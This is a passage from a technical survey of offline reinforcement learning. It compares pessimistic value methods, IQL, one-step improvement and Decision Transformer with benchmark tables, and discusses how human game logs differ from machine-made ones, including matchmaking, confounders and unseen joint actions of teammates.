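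Kumar and colleagues checked the bound by subtracting the true value of each trained policy from the value its method predicted.

| Hopper log | CQL | Lowest of 20 value networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −7.5 | 885,000 | 4.3 |
| History of a training run | −10.9 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43.2 | 24,050 | 65.9 |

CQL's estimates were too low in all three cases. The middle column shows a simpler form of pessimism. The learner trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. This method fails when all the networks overestimate the same untested action. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, a learner that relies on this method alone may need as many as 500 networks.

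That paper's remedy, PARS, trains the network to predict the lowest possible return for impossible actions, such as an aim 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. This helps make the estimates fall as actions move away from the logged ones. PARS also multiplies the rewards and uses layer normalisation, which together reduce how similar distant actions are to logged ones in the network's representation. An impossible aim has no obvious equivalent when the action is a choice among buttons.

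Pessimism can also apply to a learned simulator. MOPO, a 2020 method, trains a model of the environment on the log, then trains the policy in that model. It subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error from each simulated reward, so a solo attack on the crystal should earn a low reward. This protection depends on the error estimate, which can be too small where the model is wrong.

CQL can suppress good actions as well as overestimated ones. In its analysis, a policy that always takes an action with logged frequency p receives a penalty of α(1/p − 1) in that state. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for always chasing Red 2 and 0.15 for always hitting the turret. This lowers their values to 1.1 and 1.35, so the learner prefers the turret, which is the worse action. A log ten times larger with the same frequencies would give the same penalties at the same α, although the extra data would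 justify a smaller α.

Consistent with this, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random play for two simulated robots and found that CQL's score fell as the random share rose. Part of the fall may reflect the smaller share of good play. Still, the same problem could arise with human logs, where strong players' moves may be rare in any given situation.

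### Why covering one good policy is enough

Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave the standard theoretical case for pessimism. The main idea fits into a single decision. Suppose each estimate comes with a margin Γ(a), and the true value of action a lies within Γ(a) of its estimate. A pessimistic learner picks the action â with the highest estimate minus margin. If a* is the best action, then

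true value of â ≥ estimate of â − Γ(â) ≥ estimate of a* − Γ(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2Γ(a*)

The first and last steps follow from the margins, and the middle one from how the learner chose â. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best action, and the margins of bad actions do not affect this bound. If the margins are 0.1 for the three logged actions and 10 for the crystal attack, the pessimistic scores are 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 and −5, and the learner chases Red 2. A learner that takes the highest raw estimate attacks the crystal instead, and its loss can be as large as Γ(a*) + Γ(â), which is 10.1 here.

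Over a whole game, the bound is twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. A log can therefore be sufficient if it covers what one good policy would do, even if it contains almost nothing else, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. If the log misses the best policy but covers a decent one, then by the same argument the learner should perform nearly as well as the decent one.

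Single-policy coverage is a much weaker condition than the one in the general result of Kumar and colleagues (2019), whose bound depends on how far any permitted policy might stray from the log. But the argument needs valid uncertainty margins. Visit counts can supply these when values are stored in a table, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues call measuring this kind of uncertainty notoriously difficult for neural networks. CQL and similar methods use the idea without having such margins. Single-policy coverage also assumes that nobody is trying to exploit the learner, and the later section on opponents explains why the log must cover more when someone is.

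### Learning only from logged actions

A learner can also avoid using the value of an untested action. The simplest way is to replace the maximum in the target with the value of the action that the player took next. In the example, the next state's value then averages 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.3, and the target averages 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.77. The crystal attack has no effect on this target. However, the resulting values measure how well the logged players did, which may be far below what a better policy could do.

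*Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, moves from the average towards the best logged action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate state value V(s) on the loss

w × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]²

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. The result is called an *expectile*. With τ = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and V is the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, being too low costs nine times as much as being too high, so V moves up.

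| τ | V of the next state | Target for Blue 1's row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | 2.34 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches 2.0, the value of the best logged action. The calculation never uses the estimate of 5.0 for the crystal attack.

The Q-network then trains on the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two steps separate so that lucky results don't make an action look better than it is. Suppose Blue 1 charges at the enemy base and, one time in ten, all three enemies happen to be elsewhere. An expectile taken over results would give that one success too much weight. In IQL, Q first averages over the results of each action, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. Luck can still distort the estimate when an action appears only once or twice, because there are few results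 to average.

To turn these values into a policy, IQL uses *advantage-weighted cloning*. It imitates the logged actions, but gives each one a weight of

exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where β sets how strongly value matters. With β = 0, this is plain cloning. With β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for walking robots, the policy in the example would chase Red 2 in 47% of visits instead of 10%. With β = 10, which they used for mazes, it would chase in 97%. The crystal attack has no rows to weight. A network could still give it a little probability by generalising from other states, but its inflated value would play no part.

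The method therefore depends on some player in the log having made the good move. If players aimed only at 20 and 40 degrees and the best aim was 30, weighting their examples gives no direct credit to 30. A high τ also makes training harder and more sensitive to any errors among the logged actions.

### Improving only once

Brandfonbrener and colleagues asked whether a learner needs to re-estimate values. Their *one-step improvement* method estimates the value of the behaviour policy, uses those estimates to find a better policy, and stops. Its Q-value for chasing Red 2 estimates only how good it is to chase now and play like the people in the log afterwards.

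The crystal attack cannot distort those estimates, because the targets use only logged actions. The policy could still choose that attack in the single improvement step, so the researchers constrained that step too. In one version, the policy samples several actions from a clone and takes the one with the highest estimated value. In another, it maximises estimated value minus a penalty for actions that are unlikely under the clone.

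One test of the effect of repetition used the same penalty in one-step, multi-step and continually updated versions of the method. On a log from a half-trained Hopper policy, these versions scored 83.3, 53.0 and 54.2 respectively. In the repeated versions, the policy moves away from the data, so fewer rows are relevant to it. It also exploits errors in estimates that come from the same rows, and each round passes some of those errors to the next.

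*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) uses the same idea for discrete actions. It estimates the value of the logged behaviour and acts greedily only at deployment. This stops errors from spreading during training, but greedy play can still select an action whose value is overestimated, so the method also regularises the estimates.

A single policy improvement is not enough when good play requires a long chain of changes. On random HalfCheetah data, the continually updated version scored 16.3 and the one-step version 6.9. Kostrikov and colleagues showed the problem more clearly in a U-shaped maze, using data from one perfect run and 99 random ones. Under random behaviour, even a state on the right path has a low value, because the player will probably wander off. The one-step values fell almost to zero far from the goal, while IQL's stayed close to the true optimal values.

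Brandfonbrener and colleagues advise improving the policy repeatedly when the log is large and covers many actions, and only once when the logged behaviour is already good but covers few actions. Logs of human matches might fit either case, depending on how the players varied.

### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. For each moment in the log, it calculates the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that moment to the end of the match. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to predict the player's action from the returns-to-go, the states and the earlier actions. To make the network play well, the user enters a high return, and the network predicts what a player who went on to get that return would have done.

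The method does not estimate values or bootstrap, so it does not give the crystal attack a false value of 5.0. But if the user asks for a return higher than any in the log, the network has to extrapolate and may not choose a sensible action.

Luck causes a different problem. Suppose Blue 1 can besiege the base, which always returns 5, or rush it, which returns 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The rush returns −8 on average, but every match in the log with a return of 10 contains a rush, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 will rush. More data would not fix this. A method that averages over results, such as Q-learning, would value the rush at −8 and avoid it.

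In a match between people, opponents' mistakes are part of what looks like luck. A reckless attack may have succeeded because an opponent, Red 1, was not paying attention, and the policy cannot make that happen again. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proposed grouping similar matches and conditioning on each group's average return, which removes much of the credit for lucky outcomes.

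Return conditioning also combines parts of different matches poorly. Kostrikov and colleagues compared most of these methods on nine walking and running logs and on six AntMaze logs, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze. The logs from the larger mazes contain few or no complete good runs, so a learner has to join pieces of several. The figures are averages of their published scores.

| Method | Walking and running | AntMaze |
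|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 18.7 |
| One-step improvement | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

In the walking tasks, discarding the worst 90% of episodes came within four points of the best method. The methods differed much more in the mazes, where those that pass values back through many states did best, although TD3+BC also does this and struggled.

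### When offline learning should beat a clone

Behavioral cloning is at a disadvantage when a log contains only bad or mixed play. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) finds that offline learning can do better in some environments even when the log comes from experts and cloning seems the natural choice, particularly if rewards are sparse or only a few decisions determine the result.

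In a long match, Blue 1 may have many equally good routes to the middle turret but only one good moment to start a fight. A clone is trained to copy each player's route as closely as the timing of the fight. A value learner can learn from the match result that the route hardly matters, but this helps only if the log contains enough variety to show the difference and the reward is reliable.

The paper also finds that offline learning from sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning from expert data, especially on long tasks. Noisy players get into bad positions and recover from them, so their logs contain examples of recovery that a perfect expert's log lacks.

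One of the paper's algorithms is simple. It estimates how often each action occurs in each state, excludes actions whose frequency is below a threshold b, and runs ordinary value learning on the rest. The crystal attack has a frequency of zero, so the algorithm excludes it and it doesn't affect any value estimate.

Comparisons with cloning depend on how well researchers train the clone. On human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, Kumar and colleagues reported scores of 37.5 for CQL and 34.4 for a clone. A year later, Kostrikov and colleagues listed the same score for CQL but 63.9 for a clone. The earlier claim that CQL was the only offline method to beat cloning on such tasks therefore rests partly on a weak clone. A later section covers results on human game replays, which provide a more direct test.

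### Values, policies or long games

By 2024, researchers had many ways to limit value overestimation, and they began to disagree about which remaining problem mattered most. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) found that changing *policy extraction*, the step that turns value estimates into a policy, often mattered more than changing how the values were learned. Advantage-weighted cloning made poor use of good value estimates. Adjusting the policy along the value network's gradient while keeping it close to the logged actions, as TD3+BC does, often worked better. Policies also often failed in states outside the log, even when they acted well in logged ones.

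*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this further by using a clone to propose actions during play and a value network to select among them. The paper argues that training one policy both to imitate and to seek high values amplifies value errors and forces a compromise between the two aims. Separating the two roles also makes each part easier to examine. But if an excellent move is so rare in the log that the clone never proposes it, the value network cannot select it.

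*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) treats this kind of selection and the TD3+BC type as the two standard extraction methods. Selection suits logs in which players respond to the same situation in different ways, because an expressive clone can produce dodges to the left and to the right without averaging them.

Choi and colleagues asked whether a policy should improve in one large step or several small ones. They trained a chain of four policies. The first stays near the logged actions, and each later one stays near the policy before it. Only the first policy supplies actions for the value targets, and only the last one plays. Choi and colleagues compared this method with TD3+BC on nine D4RL tasks, using the same overall improvement budget.

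| Size of the improvement budget | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 1.5) | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Medium (above 1.5, up to 10) | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Large (above 10, up to 40) | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC's scores fall steeply as its policy is tied less closely to the log. The chain of policies, each tied to the one before, scores much higher in the middle range, but the extra steps account for only part of the gain. The last policy beat the first by 9.1 points on average in that range, so the first already averaged about 71. That first policy stays closer to the log than TD3+BC's does, so its value network learns from more familiar actions. Tying the later policies to the first one instead made little difference on average. The result fits both sides of the dispute, because changing the policy also changed how the values were learned.

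Choi and colleagues also found that following the value network's slope was not always the better choice. On two expert logs, advantage-weighted cloning kept high scores where a slope-based method failed, although the two settings were not strictly comparable.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park and colleagues shifted their emphasis to the *horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and its eventual result. They trained offline methods on logs of up to a billion steps and found that many stopped improving well before they solved the hardest tasks. They argued that the long horizon was the main cause, because errors accumulate over it. For example, if every bootstrapped target adds an error of 0.05 in the same direction, the error over 1,000 decisions is 50, ignoring discounting. If each target instead includes the next ten logged rewards before it bootstraps, there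 are only 100 bootstrapping steps and the error is 5.

The drawback of the longer targets is that they include the effects of whatever the player did next. If Blue 1 makes a good attack and then wanders off, the wandering lowers the attack's estimated value in a ten-step target. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the length. The method continues along the logged match only while the value network scores the next logged action at least as high as the best of N actions proposed by a clone. In the example, it would continue through a chase, worth 2.0. It would stop at a turret hit, worth 1.5, if the clone had proposed a chase. In the paper's experiments, the method avoided the failures of both fixed approaches on a combination-lock task, and on long benchmark tasks it did better than earlier ways of shortening the horizon.

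Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, also say that accurate value estimates are decisive in long tasks. Their method learns how far ahead to look and which intermediate state to aim for. It outperformed methods that looked a fixed distance ahead across 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark.

However, shortening the horizon can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can happen when objectives are limited to fixed-length pieces of play, even with unlimited data and no randomness. Suppose two openings earn identical rewards for ten moves, but only one leads to a win at move 50. A learner that scores them only on those ten moves cannot tell which is better. Adding a value estimate at the end of the ten moves could distinguish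 them, but the learner would again depend on that estimate being right.

As of late 2026, the evidence does not point to a single bottleneck or remedy. Policy extraction can be the weak point in short tasks with broad data, while values are harder to estimate in long tasks. Both problems are likely to matter in *Honor of Kings*, where a match involves thousands of decisions and rewards that partly depend on what happens much later. These studies, however, involve one learner in a simulated environment. Choosing actions for a whole team adds another difficulty, covered in the later section on teammates.

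### Adding new play

Once a learner can play, it can test the crystal attack. In *offline-to-online fine-tuning*, it keeps training the policy and values it learned from the log, using new games. As the previous section described, training only on the new games can ruin a working policy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, mixing all the old and new rows avoided this, but learning was slow because the new rows were such a small share of a large log.

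Lee and colleagues instead train a network to estimate how much each row resembles the agent's current play, and choose similar rows more often. These include the new games and the parts of the old log that are still relevant. Lee and colleagues also start with several pessimistic CQL agents and average their value estimates. The pessimism makes the agent cautious about unfamiliar actions in its first games, and fades as real results come in.

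The starting values mattered most when the log was narrow. On a log from half-trained and expert HalfCheetah policies, an agent that started with ordinary values fell at one point to an average return of zero, while an agent that started with the same policy but pessimistic values did not. On a log of random movements, which covers many more actions, the two did about equally well.

Too much pessimism can also limit how much an agent improves with new experience. Kostrikov and colleagues trained agents from three methods on a million steps of new experience in the six AntMaze tasks. IQL's average rose from 61.7 to 79.0. CQL reached 99.4 in both small mazes but ended at zero in three of the four larger ones. AWAC, an earlier method based on advantage-weighted cloning, averaged about 18 before and after. It had learned so little from the larger mazes' logs that it rarely reached a reward it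 could learn from.

PARS uses less conservative value estimates once the agent begins to play. During offline training, it improves its policy using the lowest estimate from a small group of value networks. It then averages the estimates from some of those networks online, so that one low estimate does not stop the agent from trying something useful. In AntMaze Ultra, a much larger maze, PARS was the only method in the paper's comparison that succeeded at offline-to-online training.

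New play would soon correct Blue 1's estimate for the crystal attack. But if the other five players are programs, the new rows will record only how the attack works against programs. The agent may then learn to beat its training partners while its play becomes less like the human play it started with.

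## How human logs differ from machine-made logs, from 2020

Most of the evidence in the previous section comes from machine-made logs. Human logs have different gaps and biases, and keeping the learner close to logged actions removes only some of them.

### Rare blunders

A half-trained program often does things like walking Blue 1 past the turret alone, and its log records the deaths that follow. Competent people rarely do this, so their logs contain little evidence that it is a mistake.

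*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* illustrates how much a value learner can gain from data that includes mistakes. On one simulated robot-arm task, a clone of a scripted expert succeeded in 14.5% of attempts, and a carefully tuned CQL agent trained on the same data succeeded in 23.5%. With an equal amount of data from a noisier script, including failed attempts, CQL reached 85.7%. On two other tasks, the noisier data raised CQL's success rate from about 50% to over 90%.

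A script made those mistakes, and it can fail in any situation. People probably blunder mostly under pressure or in unfamiliar positions, so even a log with many human errors may contain little evidence about errors in ordinary situations.

### Many players in one log

A log of human matches mixes beginners with experts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) shows how much their choices differ in chess, a one-against-one game. It introduced Maia, a set of programs that each learned to predict the moves of players in a different rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Each program was most accurate for players near its own band, and its accuracy fell steadily for players further away.

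Players of equal skill also differ in style, and a clone that blends their styles may play like none of them. Suppose half the players in some position attack for three decisions in a row, while the other half retreat for three. If the position looks much the same throughout, a clone that makes each choice separately, with even odds, completes one of these plans only a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Otherwise it switches plans partway through, which nobody in the log did.

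Mixing players of different skill levels in one log also distorts value estimates. The estimated value of starting an attack, for example, averages the results of strong players, who could finish it, and weak players, who couldn't, so it may be wrong for both groups.

### Opponents of equal strength

Online games usually match people with opponents of similar skill. *Skill Issues* (2024) describes this system in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game for two teams of five. The system updates players' ratings after each match and uses them to arrange future matches. If both teams always come from the same rating band and there are no draws, each band's overall win rate is exactly 50%, regardless of how well its players play.

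The table below uses invented data to show how this affects a log. Weak teams usually chase kills and strong teams usually attack turrets. Each match counts twice, once for each team.

| Band | Habit | Appearances | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Chase kills | 990 | 494 | 49.9% |
| Weak | Attack turrets | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
| Strong | Chase kills | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| Strong | Attack turrets | 990 | 496 | 50.1% |
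| Both | Chase kills | 1,000 | 498 | 49.8% |
| Both | Attack turrets | 1,000 | 502 | 50.2% |

Within each band, attacking turrets wins about ten percentage points more often. In the combined log the difference is only 0.4 points, far too small to detect with 2,000 appearances. The weak teams' habit looks almost as good there because they mostly used it against each other. Separating the bands reveals the difference, but each comparison then depends on ten unusual appearances, so one win changes the rate by ten points.

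More detailed rewards may not solve this. Hokoff's zero-sum rewards, for example, also average zero in every band. They still show which actions earn more within a match, but a dive past the turret may earn a lot against weak opponents who fail to punish it. If the log omits ratings, the learner has no direct way to distinguish these opponents from strong ones, who would punish the dive.

The table simplifies how matchmaking works in practice. *QuickSkill* (2022) examined games that the TrueSkill rating system classed as unfair and found that the favourites and underdogs each won almost half of them. A rating can therefore be a poor measure of skill, particularly for new players. Some systems are also designed for goals other than fairness. *EOMM* (2017) chose pairings to keep people playing, and retained more players than other methods did.

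### Reasons missing from the log

Players act on voice chat, plans and memory, and a log may record none of these. Suppose in a fifth of visits to some position, a teammate calls out that all three enemies are far from the crystal. After the call, Blue 1 attacks the crystal 90% of the time, and 80% of those attacks succeed. Without the call, Blue 1 attacks 5% of the time, and 10% of those attacks succeed.

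Players attack in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of the logged visits, and (0.144 + 0.004)/0.22 = 67% of those attacks succeed. But a policy that always attacked would succeed in only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of visits. The call is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and its result. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the rows with a given action also changes how often the hidden factor is present among them. Here, the call came in 20% of all visits but in 82% of those with an attack.

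This error differs from extrapolation error because the log contains many examples of the attack. Pessimism about rare actions won't correct it, and neither will more matches of the same kind. A clone has a milder version of the problem than a value learner, which may attack on every visit. The clone attacks in 22% of visits, but its inputs don't include the call, so only 24% of its attacks succeed.

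*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) considers logs made by agents with better sensors than the learner will have. This could happen in a team game if players could see a map of the whole arena but the log did not record the map.

Sometimes the reason missing from one row of a log is in an earlier row. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained programs on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. What the robot's cameras showed ten steps before a person's action predicted that action best. If people had responded only to the current scene, that scene would have predicted their actions at least as well. A row of a human log may therefore pair an action with a situation that did not prompt it.

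### Changes to the game

Logs of commercial games can cover several years. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used 8,788 matches of the four-against-four video game *Bleeding Edge*, recorded between September 2020 and October 2022. Over such a period, developers may change the rules, maps and characters, while players copy new tactics and learn to counter old ones.

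Suppose a dive past the turret worked 60% of the time until an update strengthened turrets, and has worked 40% of the time since. If four-fifths of the log is from before the update, the learner estimates a success rate of 56%. It will then wrongly prefer the dive to a safer move that works 50% of the time. New tactics can cause the same error without any change to the rules.

Using only recent matches would avoid this but discard most of the data. Adding the game's version number to each row keeps the older matches, which can still be useful for learning about things that did not change. But the learner then has to infer what did not change, and a version number does not record changes in how people choose to play.

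### Human demonstrations in robot tasks

Researchers have compared human and machine-made logs most directly in robot tasks. These tasks have no opponents, matchmaking or updates, so they involve only some of the problems above.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes four tasks for a simulated robot hand with 24 movable joints. Each has 25 human demonstrations and a much larger log from an expert program. A score of 100 corresponds to the performance of a policy that was first trained to copy the demonstrations and then improved through online play.

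| Task | Human log: clone | Human log: BCQ | Human log: CQL | Program log: clone | Program log: BCQ | Program log: CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen | 34.4 | 68.9 | 37.5 | 85.1 | 114.9 | 107.0 |
| Hammer a nail | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 125.6 | 107.2 | 86.7 |
| Open a door | 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 99.0 | 101.5 |
| Move a ball | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 101.3 | 41.6 | 95.0 |

Every method did much better on the program's log, but that log was about 90 to 150 times larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human play. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the gap to the narrow range of the human demonstrations, which makes a learner bootstrap often from actions outside the log. Fu and colleagues found that CQL beat cloning by 3.5 to 16 points on each of three kitchen tasks with human demonstrations.

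*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a better comparison. People controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones. One set of logs came from experienced operators, and another came from six people, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. For the two easiest tasks, the researchers also made logs from programs at various stages of online training. Most of these programs never succeeded, and the best succeeded 70 to 80% of the time.

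The researchers trained six methods, and the success rates of four appear below, in percent. The clone with memory uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

| Task and source of log | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, programs | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Move a can, programs | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, experienced | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
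| Move a can, six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Put a nut on a rod, experienced | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Put a nut on a rod, six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Pass a hammer between arms, experienced | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Pass a hammer between arms, six people | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ beat both clones on the programs' logs but lost to both on every human log in the table. Memory does not explain this reversal, because BCQ lost even to the clone without memory. CQL's results are weaker evidence about human data, because it almost always failed to move the can even with the programs' log. The researchers also tuned CQL mainly on the programs' cube-lifting log, so other settings might have suited the human logs better.

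BCQ's optional second network, which slightly shifts the proposed actions, usually helped on the programs' logs but drastically reduced performance on human logs. This fits the idea that when a log is narrow, even small departures from its actions are risky. The researchers switched this network off for the human results above.

The lack of failures in human logs cannot be the whole explanation. In one test, an experienced operator made two recordings from each of 100 starting positions, one of the arm putting the can in the right bin and one of it throwing the can away. A learner that uses rewards should tell these apart, but BCQ succeeded in only 44.7% of attempts and CQL in 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for the plain clone and 70.0% for the clone with memory. The clone with memory is almost perfect when trained on about 100 good recordings alone, so the bad ones hurt it too. The best result,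 75.3%, came from IRIS, which uses values to choose short-term goals and a clone with memory to reach them.

Mixing skill levels hurt some methods and helped another. On the nut task, adding 100 recordings by inexperienced operators to 100 by experienced ones lowered BCQ's success rate from 32.0% to 15.3% and the plain clone's from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the rate of the clone with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Recent movements may indicate which kind of operator made a recording, which would let the network with memory learn from one group without blending it with the other.

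All of these figures are for the best version of each policy, which the researchers found by testing in the simulator. When they instead selected a version by its error on held-out data, or took the last one, performance fell by 10 to 100%.

### Results since 2021

Later work has narrowed the gap between cloning and value learning on human data, partly through better tuning. For the robot hand, *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* reports 71.0% for a clone and 78.1% for tuned CQL at hammering, 86.3% and 79.1% at opening the door, and 73.0% and 74.1% at turning the pen. Neither could move the ball. Without the extra tuning, CQL did worse than the clone on the other three tasks. The tuning used only the log, while the clone's results had the advantage of coming from its best version.

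Another approach learns the values of short sequences of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025), a clone proposes sequences of five actions and a value network chooses among them. The value target includes the rewards from all five steps. This avoids the drawback of the multi-step targets described earlier, because the network evaluates exactly the actions that earned those rewards. Copying whole sequences also preserves plans that a clone without memory would break up.

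Li and colleagues tested this on three tasks from Mandlekar and colleagues' six-person logs, with a million steps of offline training followed by a million steps of online play. The method did better than similar ones that valued single actions. On another benchmark, with separate results for the two phases, the average success rate after offline training was 52% with sequences and 51% without. After online play, it was 86% with sequences and 63% without. Much of the advantage may therefore come from better exploration, which a purely offline learner can't use. Committing to five actions is also riskier in a match, where an opponent can respond after the first.

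Lazzati and colleagues found that cloning often doesn't need whole sequences of actions. On the 90 robot tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an older observation did at least as well as one that carried out a sequence. For human data, some of the benefit of memory may come from accounting for people's delayed responses.

### Fixes for human logs

*Skill conditioning* gives the learner each player's rating as an input. The original Maia programs used a separate model for each rating band, which left less data for each model. *Maia-2* (2024) instead trained one chess model that takes both players' ratings, and it predicted moves better than the 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia for almost every combination of ratings. Including the opponent's rating also helps with the matchmaking problem, because the model can treat a dive against weak players differently from one against strong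 players. But matchmaking produces few uneven games to learn from, and ratings are noisy. Conditioning on a rating higher than any in the log also requires the model to extrapolate, as with Decision Transformer's returns.

*Filtering* keeps only the better players. The analysis in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* shows what this costs. If the total reward in a match is at most 1, a clone's expected loss is at most roughly

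(C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

where H is the effective length of the match, S is the number of states and N is the number of rows. C is 1 if the log matches the best policy and grows as its coverage of that policy gets worse. Filtering can reduce the first term, but keeping a tenth of the rows makes the second term ten times larger. It also removes recorded mistakes, which a value learner needs. Under even matchmaking, keeping only the winners would not work as a filter for skill, because half the appearances in the weakest band are wins. The later section on human replays describes a test of filtering by rating in *StarCraft II*.

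Jelley and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training on all the recordings first. Their model, trained to imitate all the *Bleeding Edge* players, reached one of three launch pads in 56% of attempts. After further training on 300 selected recordings, it did so in 89%. A model trained only on the selected recordings failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the model trained on all the recordings first. These results come from human logs of a team game, but the task was a walk of about ten seconds that required no teamwork, and the offline training used no rewards.

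Rankings can replace missing or misleading rewards. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward function from human rankings of recorded play, uses it to score the whole log, and then trains a policy with TD3+BC. A person can rank a strong player's narrow loss above a weak player's win, even if the two never played each other. However, ranking takes human effort, and the policy will reflect the tastes of the people who did it.

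*Reweighting* keeps all the rows but gives some more influence. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives less weight to uncertain value targets, and improved on BEAR in all four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations. But good moves that few players try are also likely to have uncertain values. If actions are instead weighted by their estimated advantage, a hidden confounder can inflate that estimate, as in the voice-chat example, where the crystal attack would get a high weight.

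Other methods try to represent what the log leaves out. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hidden variable, z, to the policy to represent the skill a player was using, and learns mainly from segments with high estimated advantage. In a match, z might separate players committing to an attack from those backing off. As with return conditioning, z might also pick up luck or an opponent's mistake. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct the missing information from other records, as they did with the Pokémon logs covered in a later section.

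*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for unrecorded causes that affect actions, rewards and next states. The voice-chat example shows why this is hard without assumptions about those causes. Successful attacks make up 14.8% of all visits. In the 78% of visits without an attack, the log does not show whether one would have worked. The success rate of always attacking could therefore be anywhere from 14.8%, if all the missing attacks would have failed, to 92.8%, if all would have succeeded. A learner that plans for the worst case avoids the false 67% estimate, but it may also reject attacks that would have worked. Narrowing the range requires a record of the calls or an assumption about how much they influenced the players.

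## Teammates: unseen combinations of actions, from 2021

So far the learner has controlled only Blue 1. A program that controls the whole team has to choose a joint action, and a log may include every individual move it needs but never those moves together. Almost all the evidence on this problem comes from machine-made logs.

Five players with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions. Suppose each player switches to an action that appears in 10% of the logged visits to some state. None of the five actions is unusual, but if the logged players chose independently, the combination has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A log with 100,000 visits to that state would have about a 37% chance of not containing the combination. In Hokoff, where each hero has about 22 million action combinations, a team of three has about 10²² joint actions.

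Yang, Ma and colleagues, in *Believe What You See* (2021), worked out how errors spread from unseen combinations to logged ones. Suppose the same joint action always has the same result, and at each step the new policy leads to an unseen combination with probability p. If ε is the largest new error at any unseen combination, the error at a logged one is at most

γpε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each player independently has a 5% chance of taking the team outside the log. Going from one player to five raises p from 5% to 23% and the bound from 3.1ε to 6.7ε.

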